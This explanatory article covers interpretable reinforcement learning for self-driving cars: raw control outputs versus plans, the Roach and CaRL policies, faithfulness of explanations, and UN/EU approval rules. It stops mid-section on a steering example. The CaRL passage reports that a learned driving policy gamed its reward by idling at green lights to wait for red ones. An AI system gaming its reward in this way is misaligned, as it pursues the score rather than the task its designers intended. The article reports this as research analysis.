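# Interpretable reinforcement learning for autonomous driving: the problem with raw control commands and the alternatives

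## How a car learns to drive by reinforcement learning

Interpretable reinforcement learning for autonomous driving is the study of driving programs that learn by trial and error and whose behaviour people can understand. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for what happens, and adjusts itself to score higher. In driving research, the result is usually a neural network that takes in a description of the traffic around the car and outputs a steering value and a throttle or brake value many times a second. A person reading those values cannot tell which path the car will follow over the next few seconds, or why. How much that matters depends partly on the network's role in the self-driving system and on how it learned to drive.

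### Perception, planning and control

Engineers usually divide a self-driving system into three parts. Perception turns camera, lidar and radar readings into a description of the scene, including the position of the lanes and the positions and speeds of other road users. Planning determines what the car should do. Control turns the plan into control commands, which are steering, throttle and brake values for one time step, usually a tenth of a second or less.

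*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) describes three layers of planning. Route planning finds a way to the destination over the road network, as a satnav does, and ignores other traffic. Behaviour planning picks a manoeuvre, a named action lasting seconds, such as following the car ahead, changing lane or yielding. Trajectory planning then computes a trajectory, a sequence of future positions with times, that carries out the manoeuvre without a collision. A tracking controller sits below these layers. It is a conventional program that compares the car's actual position with the trajectory and issues commands to reduce the difference.

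A policy is the learned function that maps what the car observes to what it does next. It can replace a small or large part of this chain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) classifies policies by their output. Some output only a manoeuvre, such as a lane change to the left, and conventional software does the rest. Others output a trajectory, or a few numbers that determine one. Many output steering and acceleration directly, so a single network handles behaviour planning, trajectory planning and control. If the network also takes raw camera images as input, it handles perception too, and this is called end-to-end driving.

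In cars on real roads, according to Hu and colleagues, developers mostly limit learned methods to the upper layers, such as the choice of manoeuvre, and keep conventional methods underneath as a safeguard. They do this because it is hard to guarantee what a neural network will do in a rare situation. Learned policies that control everything down to the steering wheel are used mainly in simulators.

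### States, actions, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning describes driving as a loop. The state *s* of the world at each time step *t* includes the positions and speeds of all vehicles, the colour of the lights and the shape of the road. The policy, written π, assigns a probability to each possible action *a* in that state. The car carries out one action, the world moves to a new state, and the program receives a reward *r*, a single number that scores what just happened. A real car only ever has an observation of part of the state, since a van may hide a cyclist, for example.

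No one tells the program which action was right. In imitation learning, the main alternative, a network copies recorded driving by an expert. In reinforcement learning the designer writes only the reward, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here *r*<sub>0</sub> is the reward for the first step, *r*<sub>1</sub> the reward for the second, and so on.

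The sum inside the brackets is the discounted return, the total of all rewards on one drive, with later rewards counting for less. 𝔼 stands for the average over all the drives the policy could produce, which differ because both the traffic and the policy's choices involve chance. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly a reward's weight shrinks the later it comes. A common setting is γ = 0.99 with ten steps a second. A reward ten seconds ahead then counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward a minute ahead for about 0.2%, so training in effect optimises the next ten or twenty seconds of driving.

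Much of this research trains the driving policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The car drives with the current policy for a while, then PPO raises the probability of the actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. PPO clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, typically to within 10 or 20% of 1, which removes the incentive to move the policy far from the one that gathered the data.

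### Roach, the standard example

A car learning by trial and error crashes many times, so it is trained in a simulator. Two simulators, CARLA and nuPlan, appear throughout the literature. CARLA is an open-source 3D simulator, built on a video-game engine, that provides towns, traffic, weather and sensors for drives of any length. nuPlan starts from recordings of real traffic and simulates 15-second scenes on real maps in a simple two-dimensional view.

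The best-known policy trained in CARLA is Roach (short for "RL coach"), which Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021) trained with PPO in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*. It is no longer the strongest of its kind, but later researchers reused much of its design, and it is a good example of the inputs and outputs of such a network.

The main input is a bird's-eye image, a map-like picture of the scene with the car at a fixed position. The image measures 192 by 192 pixels at five pixels per metre, so it covers a square about 38 metres on each side, with some 30 metres of road ahead of the car. It has 15 layers. Three show the drivable road, the intended route and the lane markings. The other 12 show vehicles, pedestrians, and traffic lights combined with stop signs, each at four moments over the last second and a half, so that the network can detect motion.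 The network also receives six measurements from the car: its current steering, throttle, brake and gear, and its forward and sideways speed.

Two numbers between −1 and 1 control the car. One sets the steering and the other sets the acceleration, where a positive value means throttle and a negative value means brake. The network outputs a probability distribution over each number. During training, the program draws actions at random from these distributions so that it tries different ones. After training, the car normally uses the most probable values. The network runs ten times a second and has about 1.5 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

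The reward has five parts:

- up to 1 point per step for driving at a desired speed, which falls towards zero as an obstacle gets closer
- a deduction of half a point for each metre between the car and the centre line of its route
- a deduction of 1 point for each radian (about 57 degrees) by which the car's heading is off
- a deduction of 0.1 for any noticeable change of steering from one step to the next
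- a final penalty when the drive ends badly.

A drive ends with a penalty if the car hits something, runs a red light or a stop sign, strays more than 3.5 metres from the route, or stands still for more than 90 seconds. The penalty for collisions and for running lights or signs grows with speed. Training lasted about a week on one machine and took ten million steps, spread over six copies of the simulator. At ten steps a second, that is roughly 280 hours of simulated driving.

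Roach learned how to behave at junctions and on motorways from its reward rather than from hand-written rules, and some of its habits surprised people. Zhang and colleagues traced two faults to the simple rule-based obstacle detector that sets the desired speed used in the reward. Roach slows down on multi-lane motorways for cars in neighbouring lanes, because the detector counted those cars as obstacles during training. It also tends to collide after right turns, where the detector's field of view does not reach.

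Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found a stranger case in *CaRL*, when they retrained Roach from scratch. Early in training, the car sometimes sat still at green lights. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car collects the full reward for speed there without any risk. Lights in CARLA stay red for much longer than they stay green, so waiting for the next red light was a good way to earn reward. In many training runs the car eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policy still slowed down as it approached a green light, presumably for the same reason. Jaeger and colleagues worked this out by watching the car and thinking about the reward. The policy's output was only an acceleration value, which would have looked much the same if the car had been slowing for a pedestrian.

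### Experts and privileged input

The simulator draws Roach's bird's-eye image from its exact records of where everything is. Researchers call this kind of exact information, which a real car would have to estimate, privileged input. Zhang and colleagues did not mean Roach to drive a real car, but a policy with privileged input can serve as an "expert" that teaches another network that has only cameras.

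Such a teacher is needed because imitation learning has a weakness. A student that copies recorded driving makes small mistakes, and these carry it into situations that the recordings do not contain, because the expert never made those mistakes. One remedy is to let the student drive and ask the expert at every moment what it would do. People cannot easily give a steering value for each frame of someone else's driving, but a program can do so for as long as the computer runs. Besides the action itself, Roach can give the student the probabilities it assigns to other actions, its estimate of the return still to come, and the internal features from which it computes both.

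In this arrangement, the expert learns to plan from information the simulator supplies, and the student then learns to make the same decisions from camera images. Results for a privileged policy therefore cover only planning and control. CaRL, the policy developed by Jaeger and colleagues, is also privileged. They note that a perception system could realistically supply such inputs, though less accurately, and they leave the step from simulation to real cars to future work.

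### Why direct control became the default

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) classifies the actions that policies can take in around 100 papers that train or test them in CARLA. Seven of the designs are hierarchical, with one level that picks a manoeuvre and another that carries it out. Of the other entries, 62 apply the policy's output directly to the simulated car, 10 pass it through a separate controller, and 18 come from papers that do not specify which.

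The figure of 62 is probably somewhat too high, because Delavari and colleagues counted a design as direct if the paper mentioned no controller. At least 14 of the 62 also limit the policy to a few coarse actions, such as "accelerate" or "turn left", each a preset combination of steering and acceleration. These are easier to understand than a steering value of 0.137. Still, direct control is clearly the usual design in CARLA, and *PlanRL* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the expert policies that came after Roach also tend to use it.

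The reasons are mostly practical. Zhang and colleagues considered having the policy output a series of waypoints for a PID controller to follow. A PID controller, the simplest common kind of tracking controller, corrects the car in proportion to its present error, its accumulated error, and the rate at which the error is changing. They judged this controller unreliable for following a trajectory and too laborious to tune. Lim and colleagues add that tracking errors build up as the car drives and are most harmful on sharply curved roads. These errors also interfere with reinforcement learning, because the reward depends on where the car actually went, so a good plan scores badly if the controller follows it poorly.

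Better controllers exist, such as model predictive control, which uses equations for the vehicle's motion to compute, at each step, the commands that will keep the car closest to the plan. However, CARLA does not provide those equations. Lim and colleagues write that simulators like CARLA lack the precise dynamics, while Zhang and colleagues write that CARLA's dynamics model is not directly accessible. The second wording seems more exact, because CARLA does simulate wheel friction and suspension, but inside its game engine, where a controller cannot access the equations. Direct control does not need them, because the policy learns from experience how the simulated car responds. Its commands also take effect at once, with no other program in between.

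A small output is also easier to learn. A reward measures how well a stretch of driving went, but doesn't show which parts of it were responsible. Li and colleagues point out that long series of waypoints or trajectory coefficients are hard to optimise from such a signal, and that overly detailed trajectory outputs can slow or destabilise training. Two numbers per step leave much less to optimise, but small disturbances in the input can then produce large swings in steering or acceleration.

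Researchers have chosen direct control even where the vehicle equations are known, so missing equations cannot fully explain the choice. nuPlan moves its cars with a simple published formula. Most planners there output waypoints, originally because a 2023 competition required it, but Jaeger and colleagues had CaRL output acceleration and steering. They ran recorded human trajectories through three different controllers and found that converting trajectories to commands could by itself lower performance.

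The case for direct control is weaker on a real car than in a simulator, because the manufacturer can measure how the vehicle responds. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that real-world systems can use model predictive control for this reason. Researchers made the case for direct control in simulators and based it on driving performance and ease of training, not on how a person would check the car's driving.

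## What it means for a driving policy to be interpretable

Many papers on learned driving describe their policies as interpretable, but they use the word for different properties. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that machine-learning researchers often made this claim without defining it, and argued that every such claim should fix a specific definition. In driving research the word covers at least four things:

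- a readable output, from which a person can tell what the car intends to do, such as a path drawn on a map
- a readable decision rule, where a person can follow the policy's whole path from input to output
- a readable picture of what the system perceives, such as a map of where it has located other cars
- an explanation produced afterwards, usually by a separate method, for a policy that nobody can read directly (a "post-hoc" explanation).

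A policy can have a readable input, decision rule or output without having the other two. A short formula that computes a steering value from the car's distance to the lane centre is a readable decision rule, but its output is still only a steering value. Roach has a readable input because the simulator draws a picture for it, but its decision rule and output are not readable.

### Faithfulness and simulatability

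A faithful explanation states what produced a decision, whether or not the decision was right. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on a 35 mph speed sign. A Tesla read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated. "The limit is 85 mph" would be a faithful explanation of the acceleration, and useful because it exposes the mistake. "The road ahead is clear" sounds more sensible and might be true, but it would be unfaithful if the clear road played no part in the decision.

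*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) separates explaining how a system reached an output from justifying it, which means giving reasons why the output was good. The two are easy to confuse in driving, because something nearby would usually justify braking. Lipton describes a reinforcement learning example in which one model chose the actions and a second learned to produce explanations like those human players had given. The second model's explanations could be plausible without describing how the first model chose its actions.

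Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single output, such as why the car braked at a particular junction, while a global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour, such as under what conditions it brakes for pedestrians.

Simulatability is the strictest test of whether a decision rule is readable. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no standard way to measure this, and its own survey counted how often people correctly answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. Roach, which makes ten decisions a second, would fail any version of the test. It has 1.5 million parameters, and a person working through one per second would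 need more than 17 days to get through them once.

### Readable by design or explained afterwards

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for readable decision rules in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that developers should build readable models instead of adding explanations to models nobody can read. An explanation, as Rudin uses the word, is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original, so explanations "must be wrong" somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know when.

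Even an imitation that matches the original model's outputs perfectly might use different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history.

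Rudin also disputes the usual justification for unreadable models, that they are more accurate. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about equally well on data from Florida. Rudin suggests this is because many different models usually fit a limited set of data almost equally well, and a large enough collection of good models probably includes a readable one. Most of the evidence comes from tables of meaningful quantities, such as age and number of arrests. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, and that readable models can take more work to build. Positions and speeds are more like the quantities in these tables than camera images are, but a driving policy that receives them still has to choose a long series of actions rather than make one prediction.

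The main reply is that an approximate explanation can still help. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite a study in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. In another, experts who saw explanations were more likely to follow an AI system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues add that we rely on human experts whose explanations often do not match how they reached their judgements. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, compares such explanations to the simplified models used throughout science, which are useful as long as people know their limits and test them. Oh also reports a mathematical proof that some popular methods for scoring the importance of each input can do no better than guessing when used to infer a model's behaviour.

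Rudin's argument shows that a simple explanation of a complicated model cannot be complete, but a particular statement in it can still be true. "The car braked because of the pedestrian" can be true while leaving out nearly everything the network computed. The statement's value depends on whether someone can check it. In the medical studies, a trained person reviews each output and can reject it, but a driverless car has no such person on board. This reply to Rudin therefore works better for an engineer at a desk than for anyone relying on the explanation during a drive.

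Models described as readable by design need checking too. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) gives the example of attention, in which a network weights the parts of its input. Researchers first presented these weights as a built-in explanation, but later studies criticised them as unfaithful.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an opaque neural network outputs a clear trajectory. Anyone can see that the car will move into the left lane over the next three seconds, and a program can check the path for collisions. But the trajectory does not reveal the network's decision rule, because the path looks the same whether the network responded to a slow lorry ahead or to a shadow on the road.

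A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action, and some researchers train driving policies in this form. In a balanced tree with 4,095 nodes, each decision passes through only 11 tests, so a person can follow any single decision, but nobody can hold the whole tree in mind. Lipton therefore suggests two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one on the length of a single calculation, and concludes that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its trees for this reason. The tests must also mean something to the reader, like "Is the car ahead closer than 12 metres?" rather than a test on the brightness of one pixel.

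A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Rudin shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, the first for the answer "Siberian husky" and the second for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. Similarly, a heat map could highlight a pedestrian whether the network is braking for a person or has mistaken the person for a lamp post. A heat map also applies only to the image it was made for, and Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. Kuznietsov and colleagues add that importance is not the same as causation, because the importance scores can often be changed without changing the output.

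Suppose two cars stop at every red light in testing, but one network responds to the light and the other to the cross traffic that starts moving when the light changes. The explanation "It stopped because the light was red" fits both cars' records but is faithful only for the first, and the second may drive through a red light on an empty road at night. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) makes a related point about scientific models, which can predict a phenomenon's outcomes perfectly without working the way the phenomenon works. To tell the cars apart, an engineer has to intervene, for example by changing the light while keeping the traffic the same. The difference in their reasons affects safety only because the cars may behave differently in situations that testing did not cover.

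### A picture of what the car perceives

Chen, Li and Tomizuka (2020), in *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train a policy that drives in CARLA from camera and lidar images. They wanted something more informative than heat maps, which they considered weak evidence because they mostly show only which part of the image the network attends to.

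Their system compresses the recent images into 288 numbers, called the latent state. The policy computes control commands from these numbers. A separate network, the decoder, turns the same numbers into a bird's-eye picture of the road, the route, nearby vehicles and the car itself. The simulator supplies the correct picture during training but not afterwards.

Over 10,000 frames, the decoded pictures differed from the correct ones by an average of 0.032 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues call this high accuracy. But even a serious error, such as a missing car, changes only a few pixels and so barely affects the average. Their two crash examples are more informative. In one, the car hit a vehicle at a junction, and that vehicle was absent from the decoded picture. In the other, a vehicle was partly in the car's lane, but the picture showed it entirely in its own lane.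 Both examples suggest that perception was at fault, so an engineer could start by investigating perception.

However, the picture comes from a side branch, so someone could delete the decoder after training and the car would drive exactly as before. The picture might therefore include a cyclist that has no effect on the driving, or omit something that affects the steering. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that their framework shows how the model understands the environment but "does not provide any intuition about how it makes the decisions". A concept layer is one attempt to solve this problem, because the decision has to pass through the readable part.

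### Sparse feature maps and fewer infractions

*Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) makes the stronger claim that better interpretability goes together with safer driving. Its policy uses a single front camera and learns by imitating an expert, Roach. It builds on TCP, an existing design that predicts both waypoints and control commands and blends the two.

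Inside an image network are many feature maps, grids of numbers that are high wherever the network detects a certain pattern. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn added a term to the training objective, the diversity loss, that pushes these maps to respond to different parts of the image:

$$L_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{i,j} \max_{l}\, \hat{s}^{\,l}_{ij}$$

Here ŝ is the share of map *l*'s activity that falls at position (*i*, *j*), scaled down for maps that are weak overall. The formula takes the highest share in any map at each position and sums these values over all positions. With 100 equally strong maps, the sum is about 1 if they all concentrate on the same spot and approaches 100 if each concentrates on a different one. Training minimises the negative of this sum, which pushes the maps towards different positions.

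They compared the result with their own reproduction of TCP on two sets of CARLA routes, the LAV routes from an earlier project and the 100 secret routes of the public CARLA Leaderboard. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with an infraction score, which is 1 when there are no infractions.

| | LAV routes, TCP | LAV routes, with diversity loss | Leaderboard, TCP | Leaderboard, with diversity loss |
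|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score (%) | 53.1 | 61.9 | 58.6 | 70.7 |
| Route completed (%) | 88.4 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 95.6 |
| Infraction score | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Red lights run per km | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Stop signs run per km | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Collisions with vehicles per km | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The policy clearly drives better overall, largely because it finishes more of the route. The safety results are mixed. The policy runs fewer red lights on both sets, but it runs more stop signs on the LAV routes and hits slightly more vehicles on the Leaderboard. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute the stop-sign result to the baseline's slow, hesitant driving, which happened to satisfy the simulator's stopping rule more often.

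The evidence that the policy became more interpretable is weaker. The heat map's coverage of the area of pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights rose from between 6 and 9% to between 27 and 33%, depending on the town. But the share of the highlighted area that fell on these objects stayed at 1 or 2%, so the highlighted area itself must have grown several times over, and a larger highlight covers more of everything. The strength of the heat map had correlations of only 0.12 and 0.19 with the two steering outputs, so it accounts for less than 4% of the variation in either.

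Mirzaie and Rosenhahn write in their abstract that better interpretability "correlates" with fewer infractions, but elsewhere they describe it as "leading to a notable reduction in infractions". Their experiments do not support that causal claim. The diversity loss changed the network's features, which could have separately improved the driving and altered the heat maps. When they tried six strengths of the loss on the LAV routes, the driving score rose and fell between 43 and 60, with four settings below the baseline's 53. They did not report how interpretable each version was, so nobody can tell whether the more interpretable ones drove more safely.

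### Who needs which kind

An engineer looking for a fault can use all four kinds, including unreliable explanations, because they can be tested. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe one such test, in which researchers erased a pedestrian from an image and the model's output changed from "stop" to "go". This change is much better evidence of what caused the stop than a heat map highlighting the pedestrian.

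A safety driver, who sits behind the wheel to take over when the system fails, has a few seconds at most to react. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a four-second warning produced faster but worse takeovers than a seven-second one. The safety driver can quickly check a planned path and a picture of the detected vehicles against the view through the windscreen, and doesn't need the reason for the manoeuvre until later.

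Passengers mostly want to know what the car is about to do and whether to trust it. Kuznietsov and colleagues hope explanations will help people match their trust to what the car can do. But Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which explanations that conveyed no information produced about as much trust as real ones. An unfaithful explanation could therefore reassure passengers in a car that drives badly.

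A crash investigator needs a faithful local explanation of one event and has weeks to find it. Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl with no witnesses. They propose that cars log each action with its explanation. If the explanations are plausible but not faithful, the log could mislead the investigation. The car should therefore also record its inputs and the exact version of the network, so that investigators can rerun the decision, changing one thing at a time.

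An approval authority has to judge how the car will behave in situations that nobody has yet observed. That requires global knowledge of the policy, which a decision rule small enough to read in full could provide, but local explanations would not, however many there were and however faithful. For a large network, the authority has to rely on tests and on limits that other software enforces. A readable output helps with both because it gives the tester or the software a definite plan to check.

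## The argument that raw control commands stand in the way of safety approval

An approval authority might reasonably prefer a policy that produces a plan it can check. That preference leads to an argument against policies whose only outputs are control commands:

1. An authority should approve a self-driving car only if it has reasons to believe the car is safe, beyond a record of good behaviour.
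2. Those reasons require knowing what the car intends before it acts, and why it acted after a crash.
3. Control commands reveal neither.
4. So policies that output control commands are hard to approve.

The first two premises could describe what regulators require today or what they ought to require. The text of the rules can show whether a manufacturer would struggle to win approval for a driving policy that outputs raw control commands, but not what regulators ought to require, since the rules may be too lax.

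### Premise 1: approval needs more than a good record

A short record without a fatal crash proves little, because fatal crashes are rare. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets out the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. That is far more driving than most manufacturers could do before launch. A record also covers only the situations that came up and the software version in use at the time. Retraining a network can change its behaviour in situations where no change was intended.

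The usual alternative is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle on one route in daylight. Its main claim, that the shuttle is acceptably safe there, would rest on narrower claims: the shuttle detects pedestrians early enough, it yields at the two crossings on the route, and it stops safely if a sensor fails. Each narrower claim needs evidence, such as test results, and a reason to think the evidence is sufficient. An assessor can then challenge any step in the argument, for instance by pointing out that nobody tested the crossings in low sun.

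Safety cases are central to two sets of rules that the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 share most of their technical content but differ in legal force. UN regulations bind the countries that apply them, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, and these countries recognise each other's approvals. Global technical regulations are templates that a wider group of countries, including the United States, China and Canada, can each choose to write into their own law, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

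Both sets of rules cover systems that can do all of the driving under stated conditions. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes the main duties:

- The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, a set of company processes for finding and fixing hazards over the product's whole life.
- It must show that the car poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent human driver.
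- It must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and its test environments, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria.
- It must monitor the cars in service and report on their performance.
- The cars must carry a data storage system that records safety-relevant events.

Simulation matters most for a learned policy, which may have done nearly all its driving in a simulator. The law firm Sidley writes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that under the draft global regulation manufacturers must understand the limits of their simulation tools. Authorities would judge whether the evidence is suitable and could ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

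The rules give the manufacturer considerable freedom in how to show that its system is safe. In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum, hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, reproduces the statement from a forum session report. Proposed wording for the accompanying guidance, in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the competent and careful driver as a technology-neutral comparison and does not presume that any one way of applying it is better.

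Regulation No. 185 will probably enter into force later than UN News expected, which was about a month after the rules were adopted. UNECE's *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (2026) lists 20 October as the expected date for new UN regulations that the forum adopted in mid-March 2026. The same delay would put Regulation No. 185 in force around the end of January 2027.

One objection to premise 1 is that we give people driving licences based on their behaviour. An examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and never asks for a safety case. But the examiner already knows a lot about people, including that a learner who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a green coat. The examiner has no such general knowledge of networks, and a network that passes the same test might stop for the red coat but not the green one.

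A better objection is that driving behaviour provides much more evidence than a count of crashes. GlobalAutoRegs summarises research that the European Commission presented in October 2026 on warning signs such as driving too close to the vehicle ahead. The researchers used a database with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means it would rank a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. However, the database records human drivers, and an automated car might crash after different warning signs.

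Premise 1 still looks sound, but a manufacturer can satisfy it without anyone looking inside the policy. Draft guidance on the UN rules, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, suggests judging how well the tests cover the car's operating environment, its driving skills, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. It adds that none of these is enough alone. This evidence goes well beyond a good record, but all of it concerns the car's behaviour. The argument against control commands therefore depends mainly on premise 2.

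### Premise 2: the need to know intentions and causes

The need to use indicators is the best support for the first half of this premise. The EU regulation requires automated cars to signal their manoeuvres to other road users. Roach outputs only steering and acceleration, so it cannot indicate. A program could switch on the indicator when the steering value changed, but by then the car would already be changing lanes. So some part of the system has to represent the lane change before it begins.

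The EU's rules on data recording rest on a similar assumption. They list 17 kinds of event that the car must be able to record, including the start, end and abandonment of a lane change, the start of an emergency manoeuvre, and a collision. With each event the car must store its position, the time to within a second, the software version and, "as appropriate", the reason. It has to keep the start of a lane change only if a more serious event, such as a collision or an abandoned lane change, follows within 30 seconds.

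In a system where one program selects maneuvers such as "change to the left lane", a lane change starts when the program selects it. A policy that controls the car directly may never make such a choice in a form that engineers can find. They would have to infer the start from the car's movement, which shows what the car did but not what the policy planned, or train the network to produce an extra output that signals a lane change. That output would also need checking, because the network might steer left without producing the signal.

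However, an authority can test many safety requirements without knowing what the car intends. One EU requirement concerns cut-ins, where another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. The automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is at least

$$t_{\min} = \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

The time to collision is the gap between the vehicles divided by their closing speed, *v*<sub>rel</sub>. The regulation measures it when the other vehicle is 30 cm into the lane. For a car whose passengers are seated and belted, it assumes braking at β = 6 m/s², a delay of ρ = 0.1 seconds before braking starts, and a further τ = 0.3 seconds for the brakes to reach full force. The first term is the gap needed for braking, expressed as a time. The other two allow for the delay and for weaker braking at the start.

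At a closing speed of 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, the threshold is 0.93 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.18 seconds. The requirement applies if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. An authority can check this on a test track with a second vehicle and measuring equipment. The car passes if it avoids the collision, whether its braking is controlled by readable rules or an uninterpretable network.

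Someone might also reject premise 2 because a separate safety program could override dangerous commands, whatever the policy intended. Knowing the policy's intentions is useful, but a safety argument does not always require it.

The second half of the premise, about crashes, has better support. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the car brakes too late. The recorded commands show no braking until half a second before the impact. The network may have failed to detect the pedestrian, or it may have detected the pedestrian but learned that people behind vans usually wait. Or its training reward may have penalised hard braking so heavily that the network delayed braking. The commands would look the same in all three cases, but each fault needs a different repair.

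SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed guidance on this for the UN rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a manufacturer whose system is involved in a collision during testing would have to find and explain the root cause before approval. If the system helped cause the collision, the manufacturer would also have to show how the final version addresses the causes. The guidance adds no legal obligations of its own, but it shows what an authority may expect to see.

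Suppose a car brakes too late for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. Engineers don't necessarily need a readable policy to find the cause. If the car stored its inputs and the exact version of the network, they can rerun the decision without the van, or with the pedestrian visible a second earlier, and see whether the car brakes in time.

The EU's list of data for each event includes the software version but not the sensor readings. UNECE's *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026), an amendment to the UN's global regulation, specified visual images from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it. The working party on automated vehicles adopted a revised version in May. Such images would show investigators the scene, but might not be enough to rerun a network that also uses lidar or that retains information from earlier in the drive.

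The "reason" that the EU asks for is less useful than it sounds, because the 2022 list includes no test of whether it reflects how the car made the decision. If an explicit rule made the car brake, the car can record that rule. But if a neural network made the decision, a second program may have to supply a likely reason, such as "pedestrian ahead".

### Premise 3: what a steering value reveals

The EU regulation separates two kinds of driving function. Operational functions take milliseconds and include steering to stay in a lane. Tactical functions take seconds and include choosing a lane, accepting a gap in traffic and overtaking. A person who asks what a car is going to do usually wants a tactical answer, but a policy with direct control outputs only operational commands.

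The kinematic bicycle model, a simple set of equations for a car's path, shows how much is missing. It treats the two front wheels as one and the two rear wheels as one, like a bicycle, and assumes that the tyres never slip sideways:

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta$$

Here *x* and *y* are the position of the rear axle, θ is the direction the car points, and the dots stand for rates of change. *v* is the speed, *L* is the wheelbase (the distance between the axles), and δ is the angle of the front wheels.

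Take a car travelling at 10 m/s, or 36 km/h, with a wheelbase of 2.9 metres. The policy outputs a steering angle of 0.05 radians to the left, a little under three degrees. If the angle stays constant, the car follows a circle of radius

$$R = \frac{L}{\tan\delta} = \frac{2.9}{\tan 0.05} \approx 58 \text{ metres}$$

In two seconds the car travels 20 metres along this circle and turns through 20/58 ≈ 0.345 radians, or about 20 degrees. Its sideways movement, measured from its original straight line, is

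$$y = R\left(1 - \cos\frac{vt}{R}\right) \approx 58\,(1 - \cos 0.345) \approx 3.4 \text{ metres}$$

This is roughly the width of a traffic lane. Whether the car is changing lanes depends on the road and on the commands that follow. The table gives three possibilities, assuming for simplicity that the wheels can change angle instantly.

| Steering angle (radians) | Sideways movement | Final direction | What the car could be doing |
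|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 for 2 s | 3.4 m | 20° to the left | following a bend |
| 0.05 for 1.4 s, then −0.05 for 1.4 s | 3.4 m | straight ahead | changing lane |
| 0.05 for 1 s, then −0.05 for 1 s | 1.7 m | straight ahead | swerving around a fallen branch |

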